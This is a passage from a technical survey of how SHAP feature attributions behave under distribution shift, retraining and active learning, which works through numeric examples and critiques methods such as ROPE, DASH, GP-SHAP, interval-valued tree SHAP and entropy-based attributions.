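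$$\theta=\frac{b}{1+\gamma}.$$

If a new drug lowers the true effect of a risk factor from 2 to 0.5, the coefficient of an unpenalised model falls by 1.5. With a penalty of $\gamma=1$, the coefficient falls half as much, from 1 to 0.25. The penalised model's attributions look more stable, but the model underestimates the effect both before and after the change. With a large enough penalty, every coefficient is close to 0 and the attributions hardly change.

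Stability is worth pursuing when the old and new models would predict about equally well and differ mainly in how they divide credit among correlated features. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, an applicant is better served by a new explanation and a note that the old one no longer applies. Even a stable SHAP value for income doesn't measure how much a pay rise would change her score.

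In *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) propose using changes in feature importance as a warning that a model won't transfer. They studied experiments with CRISPR-Cas13d, a tool for reducing the activity of chosen genes, in two human cell lines, K562 and HEK293FT. Each example is one of 251,955 transcripts, the RNA copies of genes. The model predicts an indirect measure of the response, computed once from how the transcript's abundance in HEK293FT changed between day 2 and day 7.

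A ridge regression, a linear model with weight decay, transferred well from the K562 cell line to the HEK293FT cell line on day 2. It explained 33% of the variance, compared with 36% when trained and tested on HEK293FT. A model trained on HEK293FT at day 2 predicted day 7 worse than a constant guess would have. The researchers describe the correlation between SHAP's feature rankings as "high" across the cell lines and "moderate" across the two days.

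However, the model has only two features, so Spearman's correlation without ties is 1 if they keep their order and −1 if they swap, and no single comparison can be "moderate". The researchers acknowledge that the comparison reduces to which feature comes first, but they report no numbers that would clarify the term. The features are also two versions of the same measurement, a transcript's abundance on a log scale and its percentile rank within the sample. Either can largely replace the other, so a swap could occur without any biological change.

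The contrast between cell lines and days is also fragile. To rule out leakage from the target, Shoeibi and colleagues recomputed the target so that no transcript used in the evaluation helped define its own target. Ridge regression then did worse across cell lines ($R^2=-0.227$) than across time ($R^2=0.006$), where $R^2$ is the share of variance explained and negative values are worse than a constant guess. This reversed which shift was harder, although they report that the overall pattern was unchanged.

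### Limiting the model's reliance on one feature

If a developer knows which feature is likely to shift, one option is to train the model to rely on it less. Chau, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *RKHS-SHAP*, do this for kernel methods, which predict from an input's similarity $k$ to each training example:

$$f(x)=\sum_j\alpha_j\,k(x,x_j).$$

By the linearity axiom, each attribution is also a weighted sum with the same weights $\alpha_j$. The method can therefore calculate attributions during training and penalise their size. For a chosen feature $A$, training minimises

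$$\sum_i\ell(y_i,f(x_i))+\lambda_f\|f\|^2+\frac{\lambda_S}{n}\sum_i\phi_A(x_i)^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction loss, the second term is the usual penalty on complicated functions, and the last is the average squared attribution of $A$. With squared loss, this problem has an exact solution. Chau and colleagues use marginal attributions when they expect the distribution of $A$ to shift, because such a shift may break its correlation with the other features. For fairness they use conditional attributions, which also limit the influence of a sensitive feature through its correlates.

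One test of the method used 3,000 simulated records with five standard normal features. The label was $x_1+2x_2+3x_3+4x_4+10x_5$, and the last two features had a correlation of 0.9. After training, noise was added to $x_5$ in the test data, as if a less precise instrument had measured it. Without the penalty, the prediction error rose rapidly with the noise. A stronger penalty led to a higher error on clean data, but the error then rose much less as noise was added.

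In one linear model, if training reduces the weight on $x_5$ from 10 to 5, the best weight on $x_4$ rises from 4 to 8.5, because $x_4$ can replace part of the signal lost from $x_5$.

| Weight on $x_5$ | Weight on $x_4$ | Error on clean data | Error with noise of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 7.8 |

The errors are root-mean-square errors, and the noise is measured by its standard deviation. The smaller weight halves the error when the instrument is imprecise, but it introduces an error when the instrument works well.

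This method is meant to protect predictions, not to keep explanations stable. In the linear example, the penalty more than doubles the marginal attributions of $x_4$ and halves those of $x_5$ compared with the original model. It also does not prevent the other four features from changing places in the attributions when a developer retrains the model. Noisy measurement is also not pure covariate shift. If the labels still follow the clean value of $x_5$, the relation between the measured inputs and the labels changes too.

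### Training the explanation against a set of shifts

Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, keep the model fixed and train the explanation to remain accurate when the inputs shift. Their explanations are surrogates, either linear models or short sets of rules. A surrogate can reproduce the original model's outputs perfectly while using the wrong feature. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ always match, a model that checks whether $x_2$ is at least 0 has the same outputs as a surrogate that checks $x_1$. If the two become independent and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, the surrogate agrees with the model only half the time.

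Their method, ROPE (RObust Post hoc Explanations), looks for the surrogate $E$ with the smallest error under the worst shift in a chosen set $\Delta$:

$$\min_E\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\bigl[\ell(E(x+\delta),f(x+\delta))\bigr].$$

Each $\delta$ moves every record by the same amount. The set $\Delta$ limits both the change in any one feature and the total change over all features, which favours shifts in a few features. Because the worst common shift is hard to find, ROPE uses a separate worst shift for each record. The resulting error is at least as large as the error under the worst common shift, so making the first small guarantees that the second is small too. For linear surrogates, the algorithm repeatedly draws a record, estimates which allowed change would most increase the surrogate's error, and adjusts the surrogate to reduce its error at the changed input.

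In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, shifting each record separately breaks the perfect correlation between the features, which shifting all the records together would preserve. The algorithm can then detect that changing $x_1$ alone has no effect on the model. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that if the average worst-case error is at most $\epsilon$, then when one feature changes by an allowed amount, the resulting changes in the surrogate's output and the model's output differ by at most $2\epsilon$ on average.

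"Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations" tests ROPE on healthcare, criminal justice and education data, using differences between subgroups, such as patients from two counties, as the shift. It reports that ROPE's explanations were substantially more robust than those of SHAP, LIME and MUSE (which summarises a whole model with rules), and no less accurate on the original data. The comparison favours methods designed to imitate a model across many inputs. A Shapley attribution divides up one prediction, so it can be correct even if it imitates the model poorly on other inputs.

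ROPE also has to query the model on inputs unlike the training data, and its surrogate reproduces whatever the model outputs there. ROPE does not protect against retraining. If the lender replaces a model that uses $x_2$ with one that uses $x_1$, a surrogate that described the old model correctly will describe the new one incorrectly.

### Averaging over many trainings

For changes caused by the random seed, Caraker and colleagues propose DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP). An analyst trains $M$ models with different seeds, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages the results over the models. To decide whether feature $j$ is really more important than feature $k$, the analyst divides the average difference between them by its standard error:

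$$Z=\frac{\bar\Delta_{jk}}{\hat\sigma_{jk}/\sqrt M},$$

where $\hat\sigma_{jk}$ is the standard deviation of the difference across models. If $Z$ is between −1.96 and 1.96, the order is too uncertain to report. The method gives up completeness, because it leaves some features tied, and in return its ranking is stable.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging feature importance over at least $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in importance between two features and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference across trainings. Under a normal approximation, this leaves a 5% chance that the averages are in the wrong order. If $\sigma$ is three times $\Delta$, the analyst needs 25 models. They also report that 25 models reduce reversals to below 1%, but under the same approximation this is true only for pairs where $\Delta$ is at least about half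 of $\sigma$. If two features are equally important, each is equally likely to have the higher average however many models the analyst trains, so reporting a tie is essential.

Attributions averaged over 25 models don't describe the one model that a lender uses. The lender could instead use the average prediction of all 25. Because Shapley values are linear, the combined model's attributions would then exactly equal the average of the 25 models' signed attributions, provided that all the calculations use the same reference data. DASH averages absolute values, so its importance scores don't have this property.

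Averaging over seeds also leaves out the variation that comes from having one particular training sample. *RoSHAP* (2026) addresses this with bootstrap resampling, which draws many new training sets from the original records with replacement. It estimates the distribution of each feature's importance across the resulting models and ranks features higher if they are active, strong and stable. To study a shift, a lender could train one group of models on resampled old data and another on resampled new data, then use both to explain the same applicants against the same reference rows. If the groups differ by much more than the models within each group do, the difference is unlikely to come from the seed or the sample alone. Resampling only the old data could not reveal this difference, because every training set would come from the population before the shift.

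## Can attributions show how uncertain they are outside the training data?

One way to measure the uncertainty of attributions is to retrain the model several times and see how much they vary, and several methods report a range of this kind for each attribution. Whether the range widens for unfamiliar inputs, as a user might hope, depends on what it measures. It could measure the uncertainty of the prediction, the uncertainty of each attribution, or how much each feature contributes to the prediction's uncertainty, and these are easy to confuse.

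The running example gives a different answer for each of these. Suppose an analyst has estimated the model $f(x)=2x_1+x_2$ from data. The coefficients have standard errors of 0.3 and 0.4, and their errors have a correlation of −0.9. Negative correlations like this are common when two features rise and fall together in the training data, as income and credit score did in the earlier regression. With the reference means fixed at 0, the attributions at $(1,1)$ are the coefficients themselves, so their standard errors are also 0.3 and 0.4. The prediction is their sum, and its variance is

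$$0.3^2+0.4^2-2(0.9)(0.3)(0.4)=0.034,$$

which gives a standard error of 0.18. The prediction is more certain than either attribution.

We can apply the Shapley formula to the variance to find out which feature makes the prediction uncertain. The variance is 0 with no feature known, 0.09 with only feature 1, 0.16 with only feature 2 and 0.034 with both. This gives feature 1 a share of −0.018 and feature 2 a share of 0.052. Feature 1's share is negative, even though its own attribution has a variance of 0.09, because its error tends to cancel feature 2's.

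The input $(1,-1)$ would be unusual in data where the features rise and fall together. Here the errors add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error of the prediction rises from 0.18 to 0.68. The standard errors of the attributions are still 0.3 and 0.4, so someone who looked only at the ranges around the attributions would not see that the prediction is less certain.

### Sampling error and uncertainty about the model

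KernelSHAP samples coalitions and reference rows, which adds an error that more computation can remove. Even an exact calculation would leave the standard errors of 0.3 and 0.4 unchanged, because they reflect uncertainty about the model, which only more data can reduce. The new data would need to include records in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ. A thousand more records in which they are nearly equal would give a precise estimate of the sum of the coefficients but little information about how it divides between them.

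*Explaining the Uncertain* (Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic, 2023) compared the two kinds of uncertainty on the California Housing data. The model was a Gaussian process, which learns a probability distribution over functions instead of a single function. The paper's method, GP-SHAP, carries the uncertainty about the function into the attributions. BayesSHAP, an earlier method by Slack and colleagues, holds the model fixed and estimates the error from sampling coalitions.

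BayesSHAP gave every feature a range of about the same width because it measures how well the regression over coalitions fits as a whole, whereas GP-SHAP's ranges differed from feature to feature. Both kinds of uncertainty generally shrank with more training data and more coalitions, and the sampling error shrank more. BayesGP-SHAP combines the two methods by adding their variances. BayesSHAP's variance doesn't reach zero even when the calculation includes every coalition and is therefore exact, because the method treats any misfit of the regression as noise.

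### Are explanations worse for uncertain inputs?

Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues report in *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations* that explanations are much worse for out-of-distribution inputs. They trained an ensemble of gradient-boosted trees and an ensemble of simple neural networks on each of three datasets, which covered census income, criminal reoffending and breast cancer. The models in each ensemble differed in their starting values and in the subset of training records they used. A test input counted as out of distribution if the variance of the ensemble's predictions for it was more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile.

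They then compared these inputs with the rest on five measures. Variance is how much a feature's attribution differs across the ensemble. Complexity is lower when a few features receive most of the credit. Monotonicity is whether performance changes steadily as features are added in order of importance, and efficiency is whether the attributions add up correctly. Faithfulness is the correlation between the attributions and the change in the prediction when a feature is masked. The table shows the results for the tree models on census income, with the ordinary inputs first in each cell.

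| Measure | Exact Shapley values | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Variance (thousandths) | 0.07, 0.39 | 0.19, 0.81 |
| Complexity | 1.88, 1.96 | 1.81, 1.85 |
| Monotonicity | 0.88, 0.85 | 0.89, 0.82 |
| Efficiency | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Faithfulness | 0.00, −0.01 | 0.00, 0.00 |

The variance of the exact values rose more than fivefold, and their typical standard deviation went from about 0.008 to 0.020. Some increase was to be expected, because the researchers selected the inputs whose predictions varied most. By efficiency, attributions tend to vary more where the prediction does, as in the earlier test with counterfactuals.

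Complexity and monotonicity don't have this problem, and both got slightly worse. The faithfulness scores are harder to interpret because they are about zero for ordinary inputs too. Either the explanations were useless everywhere or this test could not detect good ones.

The 2021 experiments are good evidence that uncertain predictions have uncertain explanations, but they don't establish how explanations behave when the population changes, because every input came from an ordinary test set. An ensemble's predictions can disagree more in the middle of the data than far outside it. Each tree's output is constant beyond its last split, so a hundred trees can give similar predictions for an income of ten million even if the training data contains no income near that.

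Shaikhina and colleagues found that the estimated variance changed little beyond about 60 models. The share of the training data given to each model affected it more.

### Intervals for the true model's explanation

Retrained models can all make the same mistake, in which case the spread of their attributions understates the error. In *But Are You Sure?*, Marx, Park and colleagues (2023) therefore propose three ways to build an interval meant to contain the true model's explanation. The true model is the one that gives the correct probability of each outcome for each input.

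The frequentist method uses a result from learning theory. For a simple enough class of models, every model's average loss on the training data is probably within some $\epsilon$ of its average loss on the whole population. The true model's training loss is then at most $2\epsilon$ above the lowest training loss in the class. The method computes the smallest and largest explanation among all models that meet this condition.

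The Bayesian method needs a prior, which is a probability distribution over models chosen before seeing the data. It updates the prior with the data, draws many models from the updated distribution and takes the middle 95% of their explanations. Drawing such models exactly is often impractical, so the third method uses only the prior. It belongs to conformal inference, which sets the width of an interval by measuring how large the errors were in comparable cases:

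1. Draw a model from the prior and use it to generate new labels for the original inputs.
2. Train a model on those labels and measure the distance between its explanation and that of the model that generated them.
3. Repeat this many times, and use a high quantile of the distances as the margin around the actual explanation.

Marx and colleagues tested the methods on linear models with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. Each dataset had 100 records, and the target was to cover the true explanation 95% of the time.

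| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Simple refitting | 51% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |

Simple refitting probably failed because it used ridge regression, which tends to divide the weight evenly between two nearly identical features. Every refit then has a similar error, so resampling the data doesn't reveal it. The frequentist intervals are safe but too wide to be very useful here.

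These guarantees assume that the training records are independent draws from one distribution, but the explained input need not come from it. Suppose that $y=\beta x$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, the prior for $\beta$ is standard normal, and there are 100 training records with standard normal $x$. The estimated slope is typically off by 0.1. With a reference mean of 0, the conformal interval for the attribution correctly widens away from the data, from about ±0.2 at $x=1$ to about ±2 at $x=10$.

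These uncertainty estimates depend on a strong assumption about the true function outside the training data. If the true effect of $x$ levels off at 3, the training data contain almost no sign of it. A fitted slope of 1 gives an attribution of 10 ± 2 at $x=10$, while the true value is about 3. The prior contained only straight lines, so the ±2 does not account for the possibility that the effect levels off.

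Marx and colleagues tested a milder error by giving the prior the wrong mean. The Bayesian method's coverage fell to 75%, while the conformal method's rose to 99%. Covariate shift leaves the true model unchanged, so the intervals still estimate the right explanation as long as the assumed class of models contains the true one. If it doesn't, the best model in the class can change with the input distribution, as with the straight line fitted to $y=x^2$. A change in $p(y\mid x)$ changes the true model, so intervals built from old data are not guaranteed to cover the new explanation.

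### Gaussian processes far from the data

In Chau and colleagues' method, each coalition's value is a random quantity, because the function is uncertain. A Gaussian process makes these values jointly normal. The attributions are fixed weighted sums of them, $\phi=Av$, so they are normal too, with

$$\mathbb E[\phi]=A\,\mathbb E[v],\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(\phi)=A\operatorname{Cov}(v)A^\top.$$

The vector $v$ holds the values of all coalitions, and $A$ comes from the weighted regression used by KernelSHAP. The variance of an attribution depends on the covariances between coalition values, so it differs from the feature's Shapley share of the variance.

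The ranges can change how one reads an explanation. For one breast cancer patient, the measurements "worst fractal dimension" and "worst perimeter" had attributions of similar size, but the first attribution was much more uncertain. Chau and colleagues also average absolute attributions over patients, taking their uncertainty into account. Uncertainty raises this average. A normally distributed attribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 has an average absolute value of about 0.8, so a feature can look important only because its attribution is uncertain.

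In principle, a Gaussian process is well suited to unfamiliar inputs. With the usual kernel, which treats nearby inputs as similar, its uncertainty returns to the level of the prior far from the data. The formula that Chau and colleagues use to estimate coalition values doesn't preserve this property. It approximates the variance for coalition $S$ by

$$b_S(x)^\top\,\tilde K\,b_S(x),$$

where $\tilde K$ contains the remaining uncertainty at the training inputs and $b_S(x)$ weights those inputs by their similarity to $x$ on the known features. Far from every training input, the similarities approach zero and so does the estimated variance.

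In an example with one feature, the only training record is at $x=0$, the prior variance is 1, the measurement noise has a variance of 0.1, and the similarity between 0 and $x$ is $e^{-x^2/2}$. At $x=0$ the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.30, and the formula gives the same figure if its small stabilising constant is negligible. At $x=3$ the correct standard deviation is 1.00, but the formula gives 0.003. Using the exact prediction for the full coalition would fix this case, but with more features, every other coalition that includes an unusual value would still have the same problem. The main experiments compute attributions for cases from standard datasets and don't test inputs far from those data.

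### Virtual samples in the leaves of a tree

Another approach starts from the probabilities that a classifier returns. Utkin, Konstantinov and Vishniakov (2021), in *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions*, replace each predicted probability $p$ by the interval

$$\bigl[(1-\varepsilon)p,\;(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon\bigr],\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{s}{n+s},$$

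where $n$ is the number of training examples and $s$ sets the degree of caution. They measure a feature's contribution by how much closer it brings the predicted class probabilities to those obtained with all features known. Because each set of probabilities is an interval, so is each Shapley value, and the requirement that the values add up correctly then narrows the intervals.

With 98 training examples and $s=2$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.02. A prediction of 0.99 becomes an interval from 0.970 to 0.990, whether the input is typical or unlike anything in the training data. Utkin and colleagues' intervals therefore reflect the size of the training set but not the input's distance from it, and they have no stated probability of containing the true attribution.

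Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, make the interval depend on where the training examples fell. Suppose a leaf contains $N$ of them, of which $n$ belong to the class of interest, so the tree predicts $n/N$ there. Adding $m$ virtual samples of unknown class turns the prediction into the interval

$$\left[\frac{n}{N+m},\;\frac{n+m}{N+m}\right].$$

In one example, a leaf with 20 positive cases out of 60 receives one virtual sample, which changes its prediction from 0.333 to an interval from 20/61 to 21/61, or 0.328 to 0.344.

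The tree's splits and the reference data stay fixed, so each attribution is a weighted sum of the leaf predictions. The user chooses the number of virtual samples, $s$. The pessimistic version of the method places them wherever they move the attribution most, while the averaging version distributes them at random. Each further sample in the same leaf has a smaller effect than the one before, so the program can find the worst placement by adding samples one at a time, each where it moves the attribution most.

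To see what this does to an attribution, take a tree with a single split on income. The left leaf has 20 positive cases out of 60, and the right leaf has 3 out of 5. If half of the reference rows fall in each leaf, the attribution of income for an applicant in the right leaf is

$$\phi=\tfrac12(0.600-0.333)=0.133.$$

With $s=2$, the worst placement puts both virtual samples in the right leaf. If both are negative, the leaf's prediction falls to 3/7 and the attribution to 0.048, and if both are positive, they rise to 5/7 and 0.190. If the right leaf had contained 30 positive cases out of 50, the original attribution would have been the same, but the interval would have run only from 0.122 to 0.141.

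The method therefore gives wide intervals for leaves with few training examples, but an applicant who is far outside the data still gets a narrow interval if they land in a leaf with many of them. For example, if the last leaf contains everyone who earns over 100,000, an income of ten million gets the same narrow interval as an income of 110,000.

For a single tree, the pessimistic interval contains every attribution that $s$ extra cases could produce by changing the leaf predictions. The extra cases can fall anywhere, so they needn't resemble the old ones. But the interval doesn't cover more than $s$ new cases, a tree that grows new splits or a change in the reference data. Cifuentes and colleagues' intervals address the uncertainty that comes from the reference data.

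Zhu and colleagues checked whether their intervals predict how attributions vary when a model is retrained on 100 resampled versions of the training data. For each explained case, they computed the rank correlation between the features' interval widths and the actual variation in their attributions. The correlation was between 0.80 and 0.92 for random forests on four datasets, and between 0.36 and 0.57 for single trees. A high rank correlation means that the method identifies which attributions vary most, but the intervals could still be too narrow. Features with large attributions may also have both wider intervals and more variation, which would raise the correlation. Because the resamples all come from the original training data, the check doesn't cover distribution shift.

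For the forests, the intervals around the attributions were narrower where the predictions were more confident, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.74. This is sensible within the training data, but outside it, predictions that are confident without good reason are likely to have narrow attribution intervals too.

### Confidence intervals for average importance

Many reports rank features by their mean absolute SHAP value over a population. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) states that, until recently, no method provided valid confidence intervals for this quantity. The obvious estimate, which averages the absolute SHAP values of a fitted model, carries the model's errors into the average. In the Gaussian process example, for instance, uncertainty alone produced a mean absolute value of 0.8 for a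 feature whose mean attribution was 0.

Whitehouse and colleagues estimate the average absolute SHAP value for the true regression function, $\mathbb E[Y\mid X=x]$, using the marginal value function. Their estimator adds one correction for errors in the estimated SHAP values and another for errors in the estimated regression function. Standard statistical approximations fail at zero, where the absolute value has a corner, so they replace it with a smooth curve that approaches the absolute value as the sample grows. With a suitable rate of smoothing, the estimate is approximately normal in large samples, which yields a confidence interval.

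The method requires the spliced inputs of the marginal calculation to overlap with real ones. If two features always match, as in the three-model example, no amount of data can determine the true regression function at the splices that never occur. The paper also limits how much more common a splice may be than the corresponding real input. This condition is strict for normally distributed features, although the paper describes it as mild. With two standard normal features, a direct calculation shows that it holds only if their correlation is below 0.5 in absolute value. Features with a limited range can satisfy it at higher correlations, provided that no combination of values is too rare.

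The guarantee also assumes that all records come from one population, and the interval describes that population's average. If $f(x)=2x_1$ and $x_1$ is standard normal, the mean absolute SHAP value is 1.6. If the standard deviation of $x_1$ later doubles, the mean absolute SHAP value becomes 3.2, but a very large sample drawn before the change would still give a narrow interval around 1.6.

### Which features make a prediction uncertain?

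Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, attribute the uncertainty of a prediction to its features. They measure it by entropy, which is highest when all outcomes are equally likely and zero when one outcome is certain. For a classifier with predicted probabilities $p_y$, it is

$$H=-\sum_y p_y\log p_y.$$

The value function in their experiments is the average entropy of the prediction when only a coalition's features are known:

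$$v(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[H(Y\mid X)\,\big|\,X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Shapley values satisfy efficiency, so the attributions add up to the entropy of this prediction minus the average entropy over the reference data. A feature with a positive attribution raises the uncertainty of this prediction relative to that average.

Their main example has two independent features, $X$ and $Z$, each uniform between 0 and 1, and an outcome $Y\sim N(X,Z^2)$. The expected outcome is $X$, so ordinary attributions give all the credit to $X$ and none to $Z$. But $Z$ is the standard deviation of the outcome, and someone who needs a range for $Y$ has to know it. The entropy of a normal distribution with standard deviation $z$ is $\log z$ plus a constant, and the average of $\log Z$ is −1. The entropy attributions are therefore

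$$\phi_X=0,\qquad \phi_Z=\log z+1.$$

At $z=0.1$ the attribution of $Z$ is −1.3, because the outcome is unusually predictable. At $z=0.9$ it is 0.9.

Watson and colleagues also study other value functions. One uses the entropy of $Y$ given only the known features, without first filling in the others. It would give $X$ some credit in this example, because knowing $X$ helps predict $Y$. Another measures how far the distribution of $Y$ given the known features is from its distribution given all of them. Its attributions add up to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full prediction and the overall distribution of outcomes. Unlike explanations of a model's error, all of these can be computed without the true outcome, which is useful because labels often arrive long after a shift.

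Entropy can come from noise in the outcome or from ignorance about the model, and an ensemble lets us separate the two. The total entropy is the entropy of the members' average prediction. The aleatoric part, which reflects noise, is the average entropy of the members' individual predictions. The epistemic part, which reflects disagreement between members, is the total minus the aleatoric part. Here are three cases for an ensemble of two models, with entropy in bits.

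| Predicted probabilities | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The first two ensembles both predict 0.5 on average, but more training data would probably help only the second. For this reason, active learning often uses the epistemic part of the uncertainty to choose which examples to label.

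Watson and colleagues also give a range for the entropy attributions of new cases. They fit the model on half of the data, compute a feature's attributions on the other half, and take the range between a low and a high quantile. The attribution for a new case falls in this range with a chosen probability, such as 90%, but only if the case comes from the same distribution. The same method works for ordinary attributions. For example, if an attribution is $2x_1$ and $x_1$ is standard normal, the 90% range is ±3.3. If the mean of $x_1$ rises by one standard deviation, only 74% of new attributions fall inside that range.

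### A test with an artificial shift

Watson and colleagues tested whether entropy attributions can identify the source of a shift. They used four datasets from the public UCI repository: Breast Cancer, Diabetes, Ionosphere and Sonar. They split each at random into 80% training and 20% test data and trained an XGBoost model with 50 trees. They then added a small amount of normally distributed noise to one randomly chosen feature in the test set and compared the entropy attributions before and after.

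The altered feature received large attributions in the altered test sets, some positive and some negative. The researchers conclude that the method clearly identifies the source of the uncertainty. They present the results as plots, but they don't count how often the altered feature ranked first or compare the results with ordinary SHAP values. Ordinary SHAP values might well have pointed to the same feature, because changing one input tends to change its own attribution most.

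The shift was also easy to trace because the noise affected only one feature, whereas real populations usually change in several related features at once. The altered values rarely fell outside the range of the training data, so the experiment doesn't test what happens beyond that range.

Entropy can be badly misleading outside the training data. For example, suppose a logistic regression predicts a probability of $1/(1+e^{-x})$ and the reference inputs are −1 and 1, where the entropy is 0.84 bits. At $x=10$ the predicted probability is 0.99995 and the entropy is almost zero. The attribution of $x$ is about −0.84 bits, so the unfamiliar value appears to have removed nearly all the usual uncertainty. If the true relation reverses somewhere beyond the training data, the model gives the wrong class a high probability, and the entropy attribution makes that prediction look especially reliable.

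An ensemble doesn't necessarily help. Two logistic regressions with slopes of 0.8 and 1.2 predict 0.9997 and 0.99999 at $x=10$, so the epistemic part of the uncertainty is also almost zero. A check that compares the input directly with the training data, such as testing whether it falls in the region of realistic inputs that ManifoldShap requires, would flag $x=10$ however confident the models are.

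## How do attributions behave in active learning?

In active learning, a developer retrains a model many times, each time on a labelled set that the previous model helped to choose. Attributions can change from round to round because the model changes, as in any retraining. They can also change because the analyst uses the labelled set as the reference distribution, and that set's distribution differs more from the pool's with every round.

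### One round of labelling

Suppose a lender has a large pool of loan applications with two independent standard normal features, and staff have to assess an application by hand to label it good or bad. The current model gives each application the score $f(x)=2x_1+x_2$ and approves it if the score is above 1.25. The log-odds of a good label are the score minus 1.25, so the predicted probability is 0.5 at the threshold. In each round, staff label the applications whose predictions have the highest entropy, which are those nearest the threshold. The lender then adds them to the labelled set and retrains the model.

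In the pool, both features have a mean of 0. The chosen applications lie close to the line $2x_1+x_2=1.25$, where the average values are $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=0.25$. The selection also creates a correlation that the pool doesn't have. On this line, an application with a higher $x_1$ must have a lower $x_2$, so the correlation approaches −1 as the algorithm becomes more selective.

For the application $(1,1)$, the marginal attributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 2 and 1 when the reference data come from the pool. When the borderline applications are the reference data instead, the attributions are $2(1-0.5)=1$ and $1-0.25=0.75$. The attribution of $x_1$ has halved, although the model has not changed. The base value has risen from 0 to 1.25, which is the approval threshold, so the attributions now explain why the application is above the threshold rather than why it is above average. This can be useful,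 but it will mislead a reader who expects a comparison with ordinary applicants.

A real labelled set also contains the random examples that started the process, so this effect builds up gradually. With 50 random and 50 borderline applications, the mean of $x_1$ is 0.25 and its attribution is 1.5. With 50 random and 450 borderline applications, the attribution is 1.1. An analyst who recomputed the explanation after each round would see the attribution of a feature such as income fall steadily, even though the model's coefficients had not changed.

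Conditional attributions are distorted more. If all the reference cases lie exactly on the line, they all score 1.25, so knowing one feature leaves the expected score at 1.25. Both features then get an attribution of 0.875, although one coefficient is twice the other.

### What the labels reveal about the model

A skewed labelled set doesn't necessarily bias a model that can represent the true relation between inputs and labels. If the model can't represent it, the fit depends on which inputs are labelled, as it did for the straight line fitted to $y=x^2$. In both cases, the choice of inputs to label determines which properties of the model can be estimated well from the data.

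Labels for borderline applications show where the boundary is but give little information about how fast the probability changes on either side of it. If we double both coefficients and the threshold, the prediction for every application on the boundary is still 0.5. We can therefore estimate the 2:1 ratio of the coefficients from borderline labels better than we can estimate their sizes. The log-odds attributions could be in the correct order but all too large by the same factor.

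Some acquisition functions use uncertainty about the model's parameters instead, and they can improve attributions. In the regression from the previous section, where the coefficients had standard errors of 0.3 and 0.4, the variance of the prediction was 0.034 at $(1,1)$ and 0.466 at $(1,-1)$. An algorithm that selects the point with the highest variance therefore chooses $(1,-1)$ for labeling. If the outcome has noise with a standard deviation of 1, one label there reduces the standard errors to 0.25 and 0.33, while a label at $(1,1)$ leaves them at 0.30 and 0.40. This kind of active learning therefore selects the cases that help most in dividing credit between correlated features.

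### A test that separates the two effects

In practice the model and the labelled set change together. Suppose that after some rounds the coefficient of $x_1$ has risen from 2 to 2.4 and the mean of $x_1$ in the labelled set has risen from 0 to 0.5. The table gives the attribution of $x_1$ at $x_1=1$ for each combination of coefficient and mean.

| Model | Pool as reference | Labelled set as reference |
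|---|---|---|
| Old, coefficient 2 | 2 | 1 |
| New, coefficient 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

If an analyst always uses the current labelled set as the reference, the attribution falls from 2 to 1.2, although the model now responds more strongly to $x_1$. If the analyst uses the pool as a fixed reference, the attribution rises from 2 to 2.4, which reflects only the change in the model.

To measure what active learning does to attributions, a researcher should choose the inputs to explain before the first round and exclude them from labelling. The reference rows should be a fixed random sample from the pool. This requires no extra labelling, since Shapley attributions of a prediction don't use labels for the reference data. For tree models, using a fixed reference sample requires interventional TreeSHAP instead of the path-dependent version.

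The test also needs a second model that starts from the same labelled examples and receives the same number of new labels, but for randomly chosen examples. Attributions change as any training set grows, so only the difference between the two models can show the effect of active selection. On a benchmark where all the labels are available, the researcher can also train a model on the whole pool and measure how quickly the other two models' attributions approach those of the full-pool model. Small changes between consecutive rounds are weaker evidence of stability, because an algorithm that keeps selecting examples from one region may stop learning about the others.

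One run is not enough, because the result depends on the starting examples and the random seed. If the difference between the two models has a standard deviation of $s$ across runs, a researcher can detect an average difference of about $0.63s$ with ten runs and about $0.32s$ with 40, at twice the standard error. Using 100 inputs, ten rounds, two models per run and 20 runs requires 40,000 explanations, which would take about nine hours at the 0.8 seconds per prediction that KernelSHAP took on German Credit in the RelShap experiments.

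Experiments that combine explanations with labelling have mostly asked something else, namely whether explanations lead to better labels or more accurate models.

### When the labeller sees the explanation

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, studied 36 people recruited online who taught a model to predict whether someone earns more than $80,000. The model, a logistic regression on the Adult Income data, started from two labelled examples, chose each new query by entropy and retrained after every answer. One group of 12 saw only the profile to be labelled, another also saw the model's prediction, and the third saw the prediction with an explanation. Everyone labelled 20 cases for an early model and 20 for a late one, which had already received 200 correct labels in a simulation.

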